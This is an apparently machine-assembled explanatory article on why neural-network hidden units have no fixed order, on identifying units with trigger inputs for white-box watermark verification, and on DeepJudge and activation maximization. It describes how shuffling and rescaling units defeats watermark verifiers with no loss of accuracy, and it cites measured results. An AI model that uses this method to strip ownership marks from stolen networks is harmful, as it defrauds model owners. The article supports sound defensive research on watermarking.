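# Identifying the hidden units of a neural network with trigger inputs

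## Why hidden units have no fixed order

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a label for what the photograph shows. It consists of layers of units, or neurons, each of which combines the numbers from the previous layer into a single number. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and their units are called hidden units. A file that stores a network lists the units of each hidden layer in some order, with one table row per unit, but the network's behaviour doesn't depend on that order. If someone rearranges the rows and changes the next layer to match, the file will be different but the network will still give the same output for every input.

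Because of this freedom, position in the file is not enough to match the units in one version of a network to those in another. One remedy is to feed both versions the same chosen inputs, called triggers, and compare the units' outputs. (In computer security, "trigger" more often means a pattern that makes a tampered network give a wrong output. Triggers for identifying units do not have this effect.) Most of the research comes from watermarking, in which a network's owner stores a mark inside it and later looks for the mark in a copy that somebody else may have altered. The owner's original is called the reference model, and the copy is called the suspect model.

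### Swapping two units

This example uses a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of three units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the products and a constant called its bias. It applies an activation function to the sum to get its response. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The output multiplies each response by an outgoing weight, then adds the products and its own bias, which is 1 here. For the input (2, 1), the network computes its output as follows.

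| Unit | Incoming weights | Bias | Sum | Response | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 1, −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| C | −1, 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 4 |

The output is 2·5 − 1·2 + 4·0 + 1 = 9.

Exchanging the rows of A and B puts B first, so the responses, read from the top, become 2, 5, 0. If the outgoing weights stayed where they were, the output would be 2·2 − 1·5 + 4·0 + 1 = 0 instead of 9. If they move with their units, to −1, 2, 4, the output is still 9. The two arrangements also give the same output for any other input, such as (1, 3), where both give 21. In matrix form, $W$ and $b$ hold the incoming weights and biases, $W'$ holds the outgoing weights, and $P$ is a matrix that reorders rows. Reordering the units replaces $W$ with $PW$, $b$ with $Pb$ and $W'$ with $W'P^{-1}$.

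Three units can be ordered in six ways, and $n$ units in $n!$ ways. For a layer of 128 units, $n!$ has 216 digits, and the counts for separate layers multiply. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (Shen, 2023) traces discussion of this redundancy to a 1990 paper by Robert Hecht-Nielsen, and *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) credits the permutation result to Sussmann in 1992. The result holds for every activation function that acts on each unit separately.

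Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, in which a small filter slides across the image and produces a grid of numbers called a channel. Each output channel counts as one unit, and its response is usually the value at one fixed pixel. Channels can be reordered like ordinary units without changing the network's output, as long as the weights in the next layer's filters are reordered to match.

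### Rescaling a unit

ReLU permits a second change. For any positive number $k$, ReLU($kz$) = $k$·ReLU($z$). Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by $k$ therefore multiplies its response by $k$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $k$ cancels the effect. With $k$ = 4, unit B has incoming weights 4 and −4, a bias of 4 and an outgoing weight of −0.25. For the input (2, 1), its response is 8 instead of 2, but its contribution to the output is still −2, and the output is still 9.

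An editor of the file can reorder and rescale at once. A single matrix then describes the whole change. Putting B first and multiplying it by 4 corresponds to

$$\phi=\begin{pmatrix}0&4&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which turns the responses (5, 2, 0) into (8, 5, 0). The outgoing weights, multiplied on the right by $\phi^{-1}$, become −0.25, 2 and 4, and the output is −2 + 10 + 0 + 1 = 9. Every combined change has this form: a square matrix with exactly one positive entry in each row and each column, and zeros elsewhere. In *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) the name for them is generalised permutation matrices with positive entries. They form a group in the mathematical sense: two changes in succession amount to a third of the same kind, and each has an inverse. However often someone has shuffled and rescaled a layer, one matrix of this type therefore undoes all of it.

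Other common components of a network make the change more complicated but don't prevent it. Batch normalization recentres and rescales each unit's numbers with a stored mean and variance. *Linear Functionality Equivalence Attack against Deep Neural Network Watermarks* (Li, Wang and Liew, 2023) shows that the compensation still works if $\phi$ is applied to the stored mean and the layer's learned scale and shift, and the entrywise square of $\phi$ is applied to the variance. Residual networks contain shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to its output, unit by unit. The same $\phi$ must be applied at both ends of a shortcut so that the units stay lined up.

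### What ReLU rules out

A negative factor fails because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Multiplying unit B by −1 changes its sum for the input (2, 1) to −2, so its response is zero. No outgoing weight can restore the lost 2, and the output is 11 instead of 9. A factor of zero makes the unit's response zero for every input.

Mixing fails for a related reason. Li and colleagues consider two units with sums $m_1$ and $m_2$ and replace the first sum with $m_1 + m_2$. Suppose that one input gives the sums 3 and −1, and another gives 5 and −3. The original responses are (3, 0) and (5, 0). After mixing, both inputs give (2, 0), so the next layer receives the same values for both. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) covers a range of activation functions and works out which linear changes before the function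 have an equivalent linear change after it. If the function does nothing, every invertible matrix qualifies, so individual units can be identified only because the function is nonlinear.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested the difference on a trained five-layer image classifier. They multiplied the weights and biases of one layer by a random matrix, froze that layer and those before it, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data). After this training, the network had lost much less accuracy when the matrix only reordered and rescaled units than when it was a random rotation, which mixes all the units.

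Reordering and positive rescaling are thus the only changes to a ReLU layer that one fixed matrix can express and the next layer can cancel whatever the weights are. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) cites Phuong and Lampert's result that, for every architecture, some ReLU networks have no symmetries beyond these two, but it also shows that a set of networks too large to dismiss as a coincidence does have others. An editor who may also change the architecture can add or split units. A procedure that searches only for a reordering and a rescaling can therefore miss some pairs of networks that compute the same function.

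### Other activation functions

Sigmoid and tanh, two older activation functions, squeeze any sum into a bounded range, which is 0 to 1 for sigmoid and −1 to 1 for tanh. Doubling the sum does not double the response. For example, the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73 and the sigmoid of 2 is about 0.88. No single outgoing weight corrects this for every input, so positive rescaling is unavailable. Li and colleagues remark that for sigmoid and tanh the group therefore contains only reorderings. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about rescaling for GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU.

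The remark is slightly too strong for tanh. Since tanh(−$z$) = −tanh($z$), reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together leaves the output unchanged, as Shen shows. For sigmoid, sigmoid(−$z$) = 1 − sigmoid($z$), so the same reversal leaves a constant that the next layer's bias can cancel. This change is no longer purely linear, and it falls outside the class that Li and colleagues analyse. Matching the units of a tanh network therefore requires allowing for an unknown sign per unit as well as the unknown order, whereas in a ReLU network the extra unknown is a positive factor.

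### An order relative to a reference, or a canonical order

Comparing two networks unit by unit requires putting their units in a common order, which can be done in two ways. The first takes the reference model's order as correct and looks for the reordering of the suspect model's units that matches it. This gives a relative order, which is defined only with respect to the reference model. Finding it requires access to that model, or at least to a stored record of its weights or responses.

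The alternative is a rule that sorts the units of any network using only its own weights. This gives a canonical order, so two copies of a network that differ only in the order of their units become identical after sorting. Shen proposes sorting the units of a layer by bias, from largest to smallest. Units A, B and C in the network above have biases 2, 1 and 0, so sorting by bias always puts them in that order.

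Rescaling a unit can change the order this rule gives. In the example, unit B has a bias of 4 after the rescaling by 4, and the rule returns B, A, C. This did not affect Shen's result, which used the sorted order only to count how many weight settings are redundant under reordering. A canonical order for ReLU networks requires removing the scale of each unit first. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) treats both symmetries as obstacles to comparing parameters, so it begins with a normalization step.

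Small changes to the weights also make units harder to identify. In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) ranked the units in one layer of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, by the sum of the absolute values of their incoming weights. The smallest gap between two units was around 0.00001. When the researchers stored the weights with fewer bits, units changed rank before the classifier lost any accuracy. An order defined relative to the original network tolerates larger changes, because a slightly altered unit only has to remain closer to its own original than to the other units in the layer. If two units have exactly the same incoming weights and bias, no method can separate them by what they compute, but confusing them doesn't change that layer's output.

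A watermark owner can use a relative order because the owner has the original network. Early watermarking schemes used neither kind of order and assumed that the units of a suspect model would still be in their original positions.

### A watermark that depends on position

A white-box watermark is a mark that a network's owner, or a judge acting on the owner's evidence, reads with full access to the network's weights and internal responses, whereas reading a black-box watermark requires only the network's outputs. *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first white-box scheme, which is simple enough to follow by hand.

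The owner picks a convolutional layer, whose weights form a block with four dimensions: filter height, filter width, number of input channels and number of filters. The owner averages the weights over the filters and flattens the result into a vector $w$. The owner also keeps a secret random matrix $X$ with one row for each bit of the message. Bit $j$ is 1 if the sum $\sum_i X_{ji}w_i$ is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. To plant a chosen message, the owner trains the network on its ordinary task with an extra term in the objective that penalises sums with the wrong sign.

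Uchida and colleagues wrote a 256-bit message into a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, with almost no effect on its accuracy. Its test error was 7.97%, compared with 8.04% for the same network without the message. The message remained intact after they pruned 65% of the parameters.

Uchida and colleagues averaged over the filters because the order of filters is arbitrary. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) gives the same reason. However, averaging protects only against reordering the marked layer's own units. The entries of $w$ still follow the order of the incoming channels, which are the units of the previous layer. In the 256-bit experiment, $w$ had 576 entries, nine for each of 64 incoming channels. Reordering those channels moves the entries of $w$ but not the columns of $X$.

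For example, let $w$ be (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and let one row of $X$ be (1, −1, 2). The sum is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9, so the bit is 1. Swapping the first two entries of $w$ changes the sum to −0.2 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.5, so the bit becomes 0. When the vector is long and $X$ is random, a thorough shuffle leaves each bit about as likely to be wrong as right. Multiplying the filters by different factors also does damage, and taking the average doesn't help because the average changes too.

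### The measured damage

Li and colleagues used these symmetries to develop the linear functionality equivalence attack, a general method for disabling white-box watermarks. An attacker who has stolen a network draws a random $\phi$ for a layer, applies it to the weights, biases and normalization values, and cancels it in the next layer. The attack requires no training data or knowledge of the watermark, and it doesn't change the architecture.

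To measure the effect, the researchers trained 20 watermarked and 20 independent networks for each of six architectures. They tested five methods of verifying ownership. Uchida's scheme uses the weights, and the other four use the responses of hidden units to particular inputs. Each method computes a loss, which measures how far the suspect model departs from the owner's evidence, and accepts the ownership claim if the loss falls below a threshold.

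The verifier misses stolen copies if the threshold is too low and wrongly accepts independent networks if it is too high, so the researchers summarised performance over all thresholds with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This curve plots the share of watermarked networks that the verifier accepts against the share of independent networks that it accepts by mistake. The AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn watermarked network gets a lower loss than a randomly drawn independent one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

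Before the attack, the AUC was 1.00 in every case. Each scheme had placed its mark in two layers, and the table gives the results after Li and colleagues changed both layers.

| Network | AUC, Uchida's scheme | Highest AUC of the five verifiers | Duration of attack (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.51 | 0.54 | 3.9 |
| LeNet | 0.50 | 0.59 | 3.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 11.0 |
| Transformer | 0.54 | 0.54 | 2.4 |
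| ResNet-101 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.50 | 0.53 | 103.4 |

With 20 networks on each side there are 400 pairs to compare, and the best AUC in the table, 0.59, means that 236 pairs were in the right order. When the attack changed only one of the two marked layers, some evidence survived, with AUCs as high as 0.85. When it changed both, the AUC of one verifier, which measures the plain distance between two sets of responses, fell to between 0.00 and 0.05. Rescaling can make that distance as large as the attacker likes, so the stolen copies looked less like the original than unrelated networks did. An owner could set a threshold to catch such outliers, but Li and colleagues point out that an unusually large distance does not prove ownership.

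The attack did not reduce the performance of any of the six networks, and the algebra guarantees this for any network. Cruder ways of removing a mark have no such guarantee. Setting random weights to zero until all the verifiers fell below an AUC of 0.6 lowered ResNet-34's accuracy by about 55 percentage points. Pruning followed by retraining lowered it by 3.6 points and took seven minutes, while the attack took eleven seconds.

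Yan, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *And Then There Were None*, had already found the same weakness in nine white-box schemes, two of which Li and colleagues also tested. The published version appeared as *Cracking White-box DNN Watermarks via Invariant Neuron Transforms* (2023). Their attack reorders units, rescales them by positive factors and flips signs. In a ReLU network, the sign flips rely on batch normalization placed before the ReLU. Flipping the signs of a unit's incoming weights, its bias, and the normalization step's stored mean and scale factor leaves the ReLU's input unchanged, so the unit's response stays the same.

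Yan and colleagues measured the share of message bits that came out wrong, which would be 50% under random guessing. The combined attack produced between 48% and 52% wrong bits in all nine schemes without changing any network's performance. Rescaling alone had no effect on three of the schemes, which do not read magnitudes. Reordering alone disrupted all nine, with error rates from 34% to 54%. This included RIGA, which sorts the marked weights at one stage of training but not when writing or reading the message.

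De Sousa Trias and colleagues observe that a reordered network still contains the signature, but the verifier looks for it in the wrong places. If the owner can work out where each unit moved and by what factor it was scaled, the original verifier works again. Li and colleagues built NeuronMap to do this. It estimates $\phi$ from the units' responses to a set of triggers.

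## One trigger for each unit

The simplest set of triggers has one input for each unit, which makes that unit respond more strongly than any other in the layer. To find unit 7 in a suspect model, the owner feeds in trigger 7 and looks for the unit with the highest response. The owner prepares the triggers beforehand on the reference model, using a technique that researchers developed to see what each unit of an image network detects.

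### Activation maximization

Ordinary training keeps the inputs fixed and adjusts the weights. Activation maximization, which Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise one unit's response. Let $r_i(x)$ be the response of unit $i$ to the input $x$. Starting from random noise or a real image, a program computes the gradient of $r_i$ with respect to the input. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the response rises as the pixel's value increases. The program then moves the whole input a small distance in the direction of the gradient and repeats the calculation:

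$$x \leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial r_i(x)}{\partial x}$$

The user picks the step size $\eta$ and a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of steps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that the problem is generally non-convex. The climb may therefore end at a local maximum, an input that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Different starting points can produce different triggers for the same unit.

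If the sum entering a ReLU is negative, the unit's response and gradient are both zero, so gradient ascent can't change the input. Starting from a different image avoids this, as does maximising the sum instead of the response. A ReLU response also has no upper limit, so users keep the pixel values within a fixed range or subtract a penalty from the objective. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) favours smooth images by penalising total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels.

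### Singling out one unit

An input that maximizes the response of unit $i$ may produce an even stronger response in another unit, so it does not necessarily identify unit $i$. Consider two ReLU units without biases, one with incoming weights (1, 0) and the other with (3, 1). Among inputs of length 1 (those whose squared entries add up to 1), the first unit responds most to (1, 0), but its response is 1 while the second unit's is 3. Optimizing the first unit's response further can't help, because (1, 0) already maximizes it.

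De Sousa Trias and colleagues optimised each trigger to raise the response of one unit and lower the responses of all the others. One way to write such a selective objective is

$$S_i(x)=r_i(x)-\sum_{j\neq i} r_j(x)$$

For the first unit in the example, the best input of length 1 is now about (0.32, −0.95). That unit's response falls to 0.32, but the other unit's response is zero, so the input identifies the first unit.

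Some units have no trigger. This can happen when inputs can't be negative, as with pixel brightness or the outputs of an earlier ReLU layer. If the example allowed only nonnegative inputs, the second unit would respond at least three times as strongly as the first to every input, so the first unit would have no trigger.

### Reading the labels

The three-unit network from the previous section, with units A, B and C, has a complete set of triggers. The table shows its response matrix, with one row per unit and one column per trigger.

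| Unit | Trigger a: (3, 3) | Trigger b: (1, −4) | Trigger c: (−4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Shuffling the units reorders the rows, but the highest number in the first column is still in A's row, the highest in the second is in B's, and the highest in the third is in C's. The owner therefore gives label $i$ to the unit $\arg\max_j r_j(x_i)$, where $x_i$ is trigger $i$.

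An attacker can break this rule by rescaling a unit. If unit B is rescaled by a factor of 10, its row becomes 10, 60, 0, and B has the highest number in the first column as well as the second. The owner then labels B twice and never finds A. Triggers b and c can't fail in this way, because each reduces the other two responses to exactly zero, which rescaling cannot change. No trigger can do the same for A, since every input excites B or C. A larger input such as (10, 10) widens A's lead to 22 against 1, but the attacker can use a larger factor.

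Dividing each row by its highest entry removes the factor. The row for B becomes 0.17, 1, 0 whatever the attacker multiplied it by, and the row for A becomes 1, 0, 0, so A again has the highest entry in the first column. In a tanh network, where the attacker may also have flipped signs, the owner compares absolute values.

Ties are harder to repair. A unit that gives zero for every trigger can't receive a label. Sigmoid and tanh units can also tie at the top of their range, where several responses may be so close to 1 that rounding makes them equal. The rule treats each trigger separately, so the labels may not match the units one-to-one, but the owner can detect a collision by checking for units with two labels or none.

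### The experiments on VGG-16

De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and their co-authors tried two versions of the idea, one needing less computation than the other, on the VGG-16 classifier from their ranking experiment, which they had trained for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10. They worked on the first convolutional layer in the network's fourth block, which has 512 units. Their triggers were artificial outputs of the previous layer, fed directly into this one, rather than images.

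The version that needed less computation used a single input for the whole layer. The researchers optimised this input to push the units' responses as far apart as possible, then identified each unit by its rank. They ranked the channels by the norm of each channel's grid, a measure of its overall size. Before any modification, the smallest gap between two units was greater than one. After the researchers trained the network for another half an epoch, or 1% of its original training, the ranking put only 10% of the units in the right place.

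De Sousa Trias and colleagues attribute the failure to units that behave similarly for the same input and therefore swap places easily. A gap greater than one also protected the ranking less than it might seem to, because in a layer without biases, doubling the input doubles every gap but also doubles the shift in each response that a given change in the weights produces. In addition, a change in one unit's response can alter the ranks of other units. If five units have responses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and retraining raises the lowest to 5.5, only one response has changed but all five units have the wrong rank.

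The more demanding version used a separate selective input for each of the 512 units. A unit loses its label only if another unit responds more strongly to that unit's trigger, so other changes in the layer don't matter. The researchers report that this version withstood all the modifications they considered: random noise added to the weights, fine-tuning, storage with fewer bits, and pruning of the smallest weights. They give no success rates for it, so it is unclear how far each modification could go before the labels failed. They also did not consider rescaling individual units, the change most likely to make the rule fail.

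A trigger fed directly into a layer also has to match the order of the incoming channels, so if an attacker has shuffled the previous layer too, the owner must first restore that layer's order. An image trigger avoids this problem because reordering or rescaling the earlier layers does not change the sums in the target layer. However, fine-tuning in any of those earlier layers can affect the sums it produces.

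### What the triggers cost

De Sousa Trias and colleagues rejected the one-trigger-per-unit method because of the memory and computation it needs, and wrote that it makes the alignment tool larger than the model. Their example layer receives 256 channels, each a 4 × 4 grid of numbers because VGG-16 has already halved the 32 × 32 image three times. One trigger therefore takes 256 × 4 × 4 = 4,096 numbers, and 512 triggers take 2,097,152. The layer's 512 filters have 256 × 3 × 3 weights each, or 1,179,648 in total, so the triggers need about 1.8 times as much space as the weights.

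This ratio is 16/9, the number of positions in the incoming grid divided by the number in the filter. The triggers take up far more space than the weights in the early layers, where the grids are large, but less than half as much in the last block, where the grids are 2 × 2. The next table compares the space needed for the weights with the space needed for each way of storing the triggers, for the example layer and for all 13 convolutional layers.

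| Stored material | Example layer | All 13 convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers as layer inputs | 2.10 million numbers | 34.8 million |
| Triggers as 32 × 32 colour images | 1.57 million | 13.0 million |
| The weights themselves | 1.18 million | 14.7 million |

The claim about size therefore holds for a single layer, and for the whole network if the owner stores layer inputs for every unit. It doesn't hold if the triggers for every layer are images, or if the owner aligns only the example layer and compares the size of its triggers with that of the whole network. Images also need only one byte per number, while weights usually take four, so the image triggers for the example layer occupy 1.6 megabytes and its weights occupy 4.7.

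Larger images need larger triggers, though. A standard 224 × 224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers, so triggers of that size for all 4,224 convolutional units would contain 636 million numbers. The network would still have 14.7 million convolutional weights.

The owner can also shrink the triggers. If a channel's response is its value at one fixed pixel, only a 3 × 3 patch of the layer's input affects it, so each trigger needs 256 × 9 numbers, exactly as many as the unit has weights. At that size, the owner might as well store the original weights and compare those directly, which is the method the researchers eventually adopted.

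Computation is less of an obstacle than storage. Reading the labels requires running the network once on each of 512 inputs, about a twentieth of the work of running it on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. The owner must run a separate optimisation to make each of the 512 triggers, but can then reuse them for every suspect model.

### DeepJudge

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Copy, Right?*, also generate one input per unit, but they use these inputs to decide whether a suspect model is a copy, not to locate its units. Their system, DeepJudge, requires no watermark. It searches for inputs on which a copy still behaves like the original but an independently trained network does not.

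For each unit, the program starts from a test example that the reference model classifies with high confidence and follows the gradient of the unit's response until the response exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the unit's highest response to any training example, multiplied by an adjustable factor. If the program reaches its maximum number of steps first, it adds no test input for that unit. The objective has no term for lowering the other units' responses, so the inputs are not selective and can't serve directly as labels.

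DeepJudge then runs both models on the resulting set of inputs, $T$, and computes four distances from their hidden responses. The simplest is the average difference in the response of one unit:

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\left|r_i(x)-\hat r_i(x)\right|$$

where $r_i$ belongs to the reference model and $\hat r_i$ to the suspect model. Another distance records only whether the unit is above or below an activation threshold, and the remaining two apply similar comparisons to a whole layer. Each distance counts as a vote for copying if it falls below a cutoff, which Chen and his co-authors set using networks that they had trained independently.

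On each of four datasets, they tested copies of the original network, fine-tuned or pruned in five ways, and independent networks of the same architecture. The table shows the average response difference for the group of copies that differed most from the original and for the group of independent networks that differed least.

| Dataset and network | Most distant copies | Cutoff | Closest independent networks |
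|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.62 | 1.79 | 3.09 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.77 | 3.48 | 6.25 |
| SpeechCommands, LSTM | 0.094 | 0.286 | 0.480 |

All four distances gave the right answer for every group on every dataset. Generating the inputs took at most about 1.2 hours, and Chen and colleagues say that testing a suspect model adds almost no time.

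These comparisons assume that units keep their positions, because $r_i$ and $\hat r_i$ are the responses of the units at place $i$ in the two files. This is reasonable for fine-tuned and pruned copies, since both operations start from the original file and leave each unit where it was. Swapping units breaks the assumption. In the small example, the reference responses to trigger b are 0, 6, 0. If someone exchanges A and B, the responses become 6, 0, 0, so the copy differs from the original by 6 in two of its three places even though it computes exactly the same function.

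Chen and colleagues considered a thief who knows both the distances and the test inputs. In their simulation, the thief retrained the copy on those inputs but could not raise both the output and activation distances while keeping the model accurate. They argue that changing the activation status of all the hidden units on the test inputs is almost impossible without completely retraining the model. However, thoroughly shuffling the hidden units can change the status at many positions with no training and no loss of accuracy. The distances would then probably be about as large as those for an independent network, because in both cases unrelated units are being compared.

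DeepJudge also has two measures that a shuffle can't affect, because they use only the network's final output. But the system reports a copy only if more than half of the available measures indicate one. If the shuffle made all four hidden-unit distances fail, only two of the six measures would indicate a copy, and DeepJudge would classify the copy as independent. Aligning the units first would restore the comparison.

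### How far to trust optimised inputs

Most doubts about activation maximization concern its original purpose, which was to infer what a unit detects by looking at the optimised image, or feature visualization. Plain gradient ascent often produces fine-grained noise similar to that in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err. *Probing the Probes* (2025) suppresses this noise with an established technique, randomly rotating, scaling or cropping the image after each step. *VITAL* (2025) matches the distribution of responses that real images cause instead of maximizing a single response. An owner who only wants to find a unit doesn't need a recognisable picture, so the noise matters only if it makes the response fragile.

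In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network processes optimised images the same way as natural ones. They optimised images for the output classes of Inception-V1, an image classifier, and compared each earlier layer's responses to these images with its responses to natural images of the same class. Throughout the first two-thirds of the layers, the two sets of responses differed about as much as responses to natural images from different classes.

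They also proved that the highest and lowest points of a unit's response are very little help in predicting the rest of it. For any method of predicting the other responses from these points, there is a unit and an input for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the unit's full range. Guessing the midpoint of the range every time is never wrong by more than that.

Neither finding rules out triggers, because the owner only needs a stored input to excite the same unit again and does not need to predict how the unit responds to other inputs. The first finding does suggest a risk that fine-tuning, which normally uses natural data, will change the responses to artificial inputs without visibly affecting accuracy. The selective triggers on VGG-16 reportedly survived fine-tuning, which is encouraging, but the size of the risk is hard to judge without success rates.

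Deliberate manipulation is a more direct threat. Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that distinguishes optimised inputs from natural ones with 99.49% accuracy and changes the units' responses only when the input is optimised. With such circuits, they gave each unit in the last layer the visualization of the unit 100 places away, so that it appeared to detect what that other unit detects. Manipulating the whole layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50, they made the visualizations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical with no loss of accuracy. This worked because optimised inputs usually cause much larger responses than natural ones. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can manipulate visualizations without changing the architecture, and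 that responses to natural images help to detect this.

These attacks mislead an auditor who optimises images on the manipulated model. A watermark owner optimises triggers on the reference model, where the attacker has no influence. But the attacker can still change how the suspect model responds to the finished triggers if they are easy to distinguish from ordinary inputs. DeepJudge keeps its inputs close to real examples, which makes them harder to recognise, but it aims for responses around or above the training maximum, and the ResNet-50 attack exploited unusually large responses. Ordinary photographs would give the attacker neither clue, but a photograph usually excites many units at once.

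## Telling units apart by their pattern over several triggers

Several triggers together can identify a unit even if each one excites many units. Suppose the owner records a 1 for each unit whose response to a trigger is above a threshold, and a 0 for every other unit. Over three triggers, one unit might give 1, 0, 1 and another 1, 1, 0. These sequences are the units' codes, and the owner finds a unit in a suspect model by looking for its code. If the threshold is zero, rescaling a ReLU unit by a positive factor doesn't change its code.

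### The minimum number of triggers

With $T$ triggers and $K$ response levels that the owner can tell apart, there are $K^T$ possible codes. Each of the $N$ units in a layer needs its own code, so $K^T$ must be at least $N$, which means

$$T\ge\frac{\log N}{\log K}$$

Telling 128 units apart with two response levels takes at least 7 triggers, because $2^7 = 128$, whereas using a separate trigger for each unit would take 128. Four levels would lower the minimum to 4 triggers, but the levels would be closer together, so a smaller change in a response could move it to the wrong level.

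Fewer triggers also take less space to store. For the 512-unit VGG-16 layer in the previous section, nine triggers are enough to give every unit its own code. They contain 36,864 numbers, 1/32 of the number of weights in the layer.

A simple way to reach the minimum is to number the units in binary, starting from 0. Each trigger then has to activate the units whose numbers have a 1 in one particular digit. Eight units need three triggers.

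| Unit | Trigger 1 | Trigger 2 | Trigger 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All eight possible codes are in use, so an error in any digit turns one unit's code into another's. If fine-tuning lowers unit 5's response to trigger 3 below the threshold, the unit's code changes from 101 to 100, which is also unit 4's code. The owner then finds two units with the code 100 and none with 101, and can't tell from the codes which of the two is unit 5.

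### Separating systems

Long before neural networks were watermarked, mathematicians studied how to find an unknown element of a set by asking whether it belongs to certain subsets. Rényi, in *On random generating elements of a finite Boolean algebra*, called a family of subsets separating if, for any two elements, at least one subset contains one of them but not the other. He showed that separating $n$ elements takes at least $\log_2 n$ subsets, rounded up, and reached this minimum with the binary digits used above. Gerbner (2026), in *A note on hyperseparating set systems*, gives an equivalent condition, that no two elements have the same list of subsets containing them. For a neural network, the elements are units, each trigger corresponds to the subset of units it activates, and a unit's list carries the same information as its code.

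A separating family can also be much larger than the minimum even when every subset in it is needed. Rényi (1965), in *On the Theory of Random Search*, proved that any family that separates $n$ elements contains $n-1$ or fewer subsets that already do so. His example of a family that needs all $n-1$ consists of subsets with one element each. This corresponds to using one trigger per unit, except that the last unit needs no trigger because the owner can identify it as the one that responds to none of the others. This method therefore uses as many on/off triggers as a set can have without any being redundant.

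The cost depends on how many units a trigger activates. Katona (1966), in *On separating systems of a finite set*, looked for the smallest separating family in which no subset has more than $k$ elements. Ahlswede, in *Ratewise-optimal non-sequential search strategies under constraints on the tests*, gives Katona's lower bound as

$$T\ge\frac{\log_2 n}{h(k/n)},\qquad h(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

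for $k$ less than half of $n$. The function $h$ is the binary entropy. It measures how much information, in bits, a yes-or-no answer provides on average when the chance of "yes" is $q$. An even split provides one bit, while a split of one to nine provides only 0.47.

If each trigger can activate at most 13 of 128 units, the entropy bound gives 15 triggers, but the true minimum is 19. (This and later figures for 128 units are new calculations from published results.) With 18 triggers, the 128 codes with the fewest ones are the all-zero code, the 18 codes with a single 1, and 109 codes with two. These codes contain 236 ones, but 18 triggers can produce at most 234. With 19 triggers, the codes need only 235 ones, and the triggers can produce up to 247. A theorem of Katona's, which Ahlswede also quotes, guarantees that a suitable set of codes exists whenever the fewest ones needed do not exceed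 the number the triggers can produce. Ahlswede proved that for a fixed share $k/n$, the ratio between the true minimum and the entropy bound approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

These results assume that the owner can choose which units each trigger activates, but a network may not allow every combination. *Separation with restricted families of sets* (2015) shows that if more than half of all subsets of $n$ elements are available, then some $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ of them separate the elements. That would be 8 triggers for 128 units. If exactly half are available, separation may be impossible, because every available subset might contain both or neither of two particular elements.

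Graph theory has a version of the problem in which the tests are fixed in advance. *New Bounds for Codes Identifying Vertices in Graphs*, by Cohen, Honkala and colleagues, defines an identifying code as a set of chosen points in a graph that meets two conditions. Every point of the graph must have at least one chosen point at distance one or less, and no two points may have the same set of chosen points within that distance. Each chosen point acts as a trigger that activates itself and its neighbours. *On Vertex Identifying Codes For Infinite Lattices* (2011) credits the idea to Karpovsky, Chakrabarty and Levitin. Some graphs have no identifying code, such as a graph in which every point is a neighbour of every other. In a star, where one central point is joined to all the rest, the smallest identifying code contains all the points but one.

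Identifying codes also exclude the all-zero pattern, so $T$ tests can identify at most $2^T-1$ points, and 128 points need at least 8 tests. A watermark owner has reason to adopt the same rule, because a unit that never responds also has the all-zero pattern.

### Collisions between random codes

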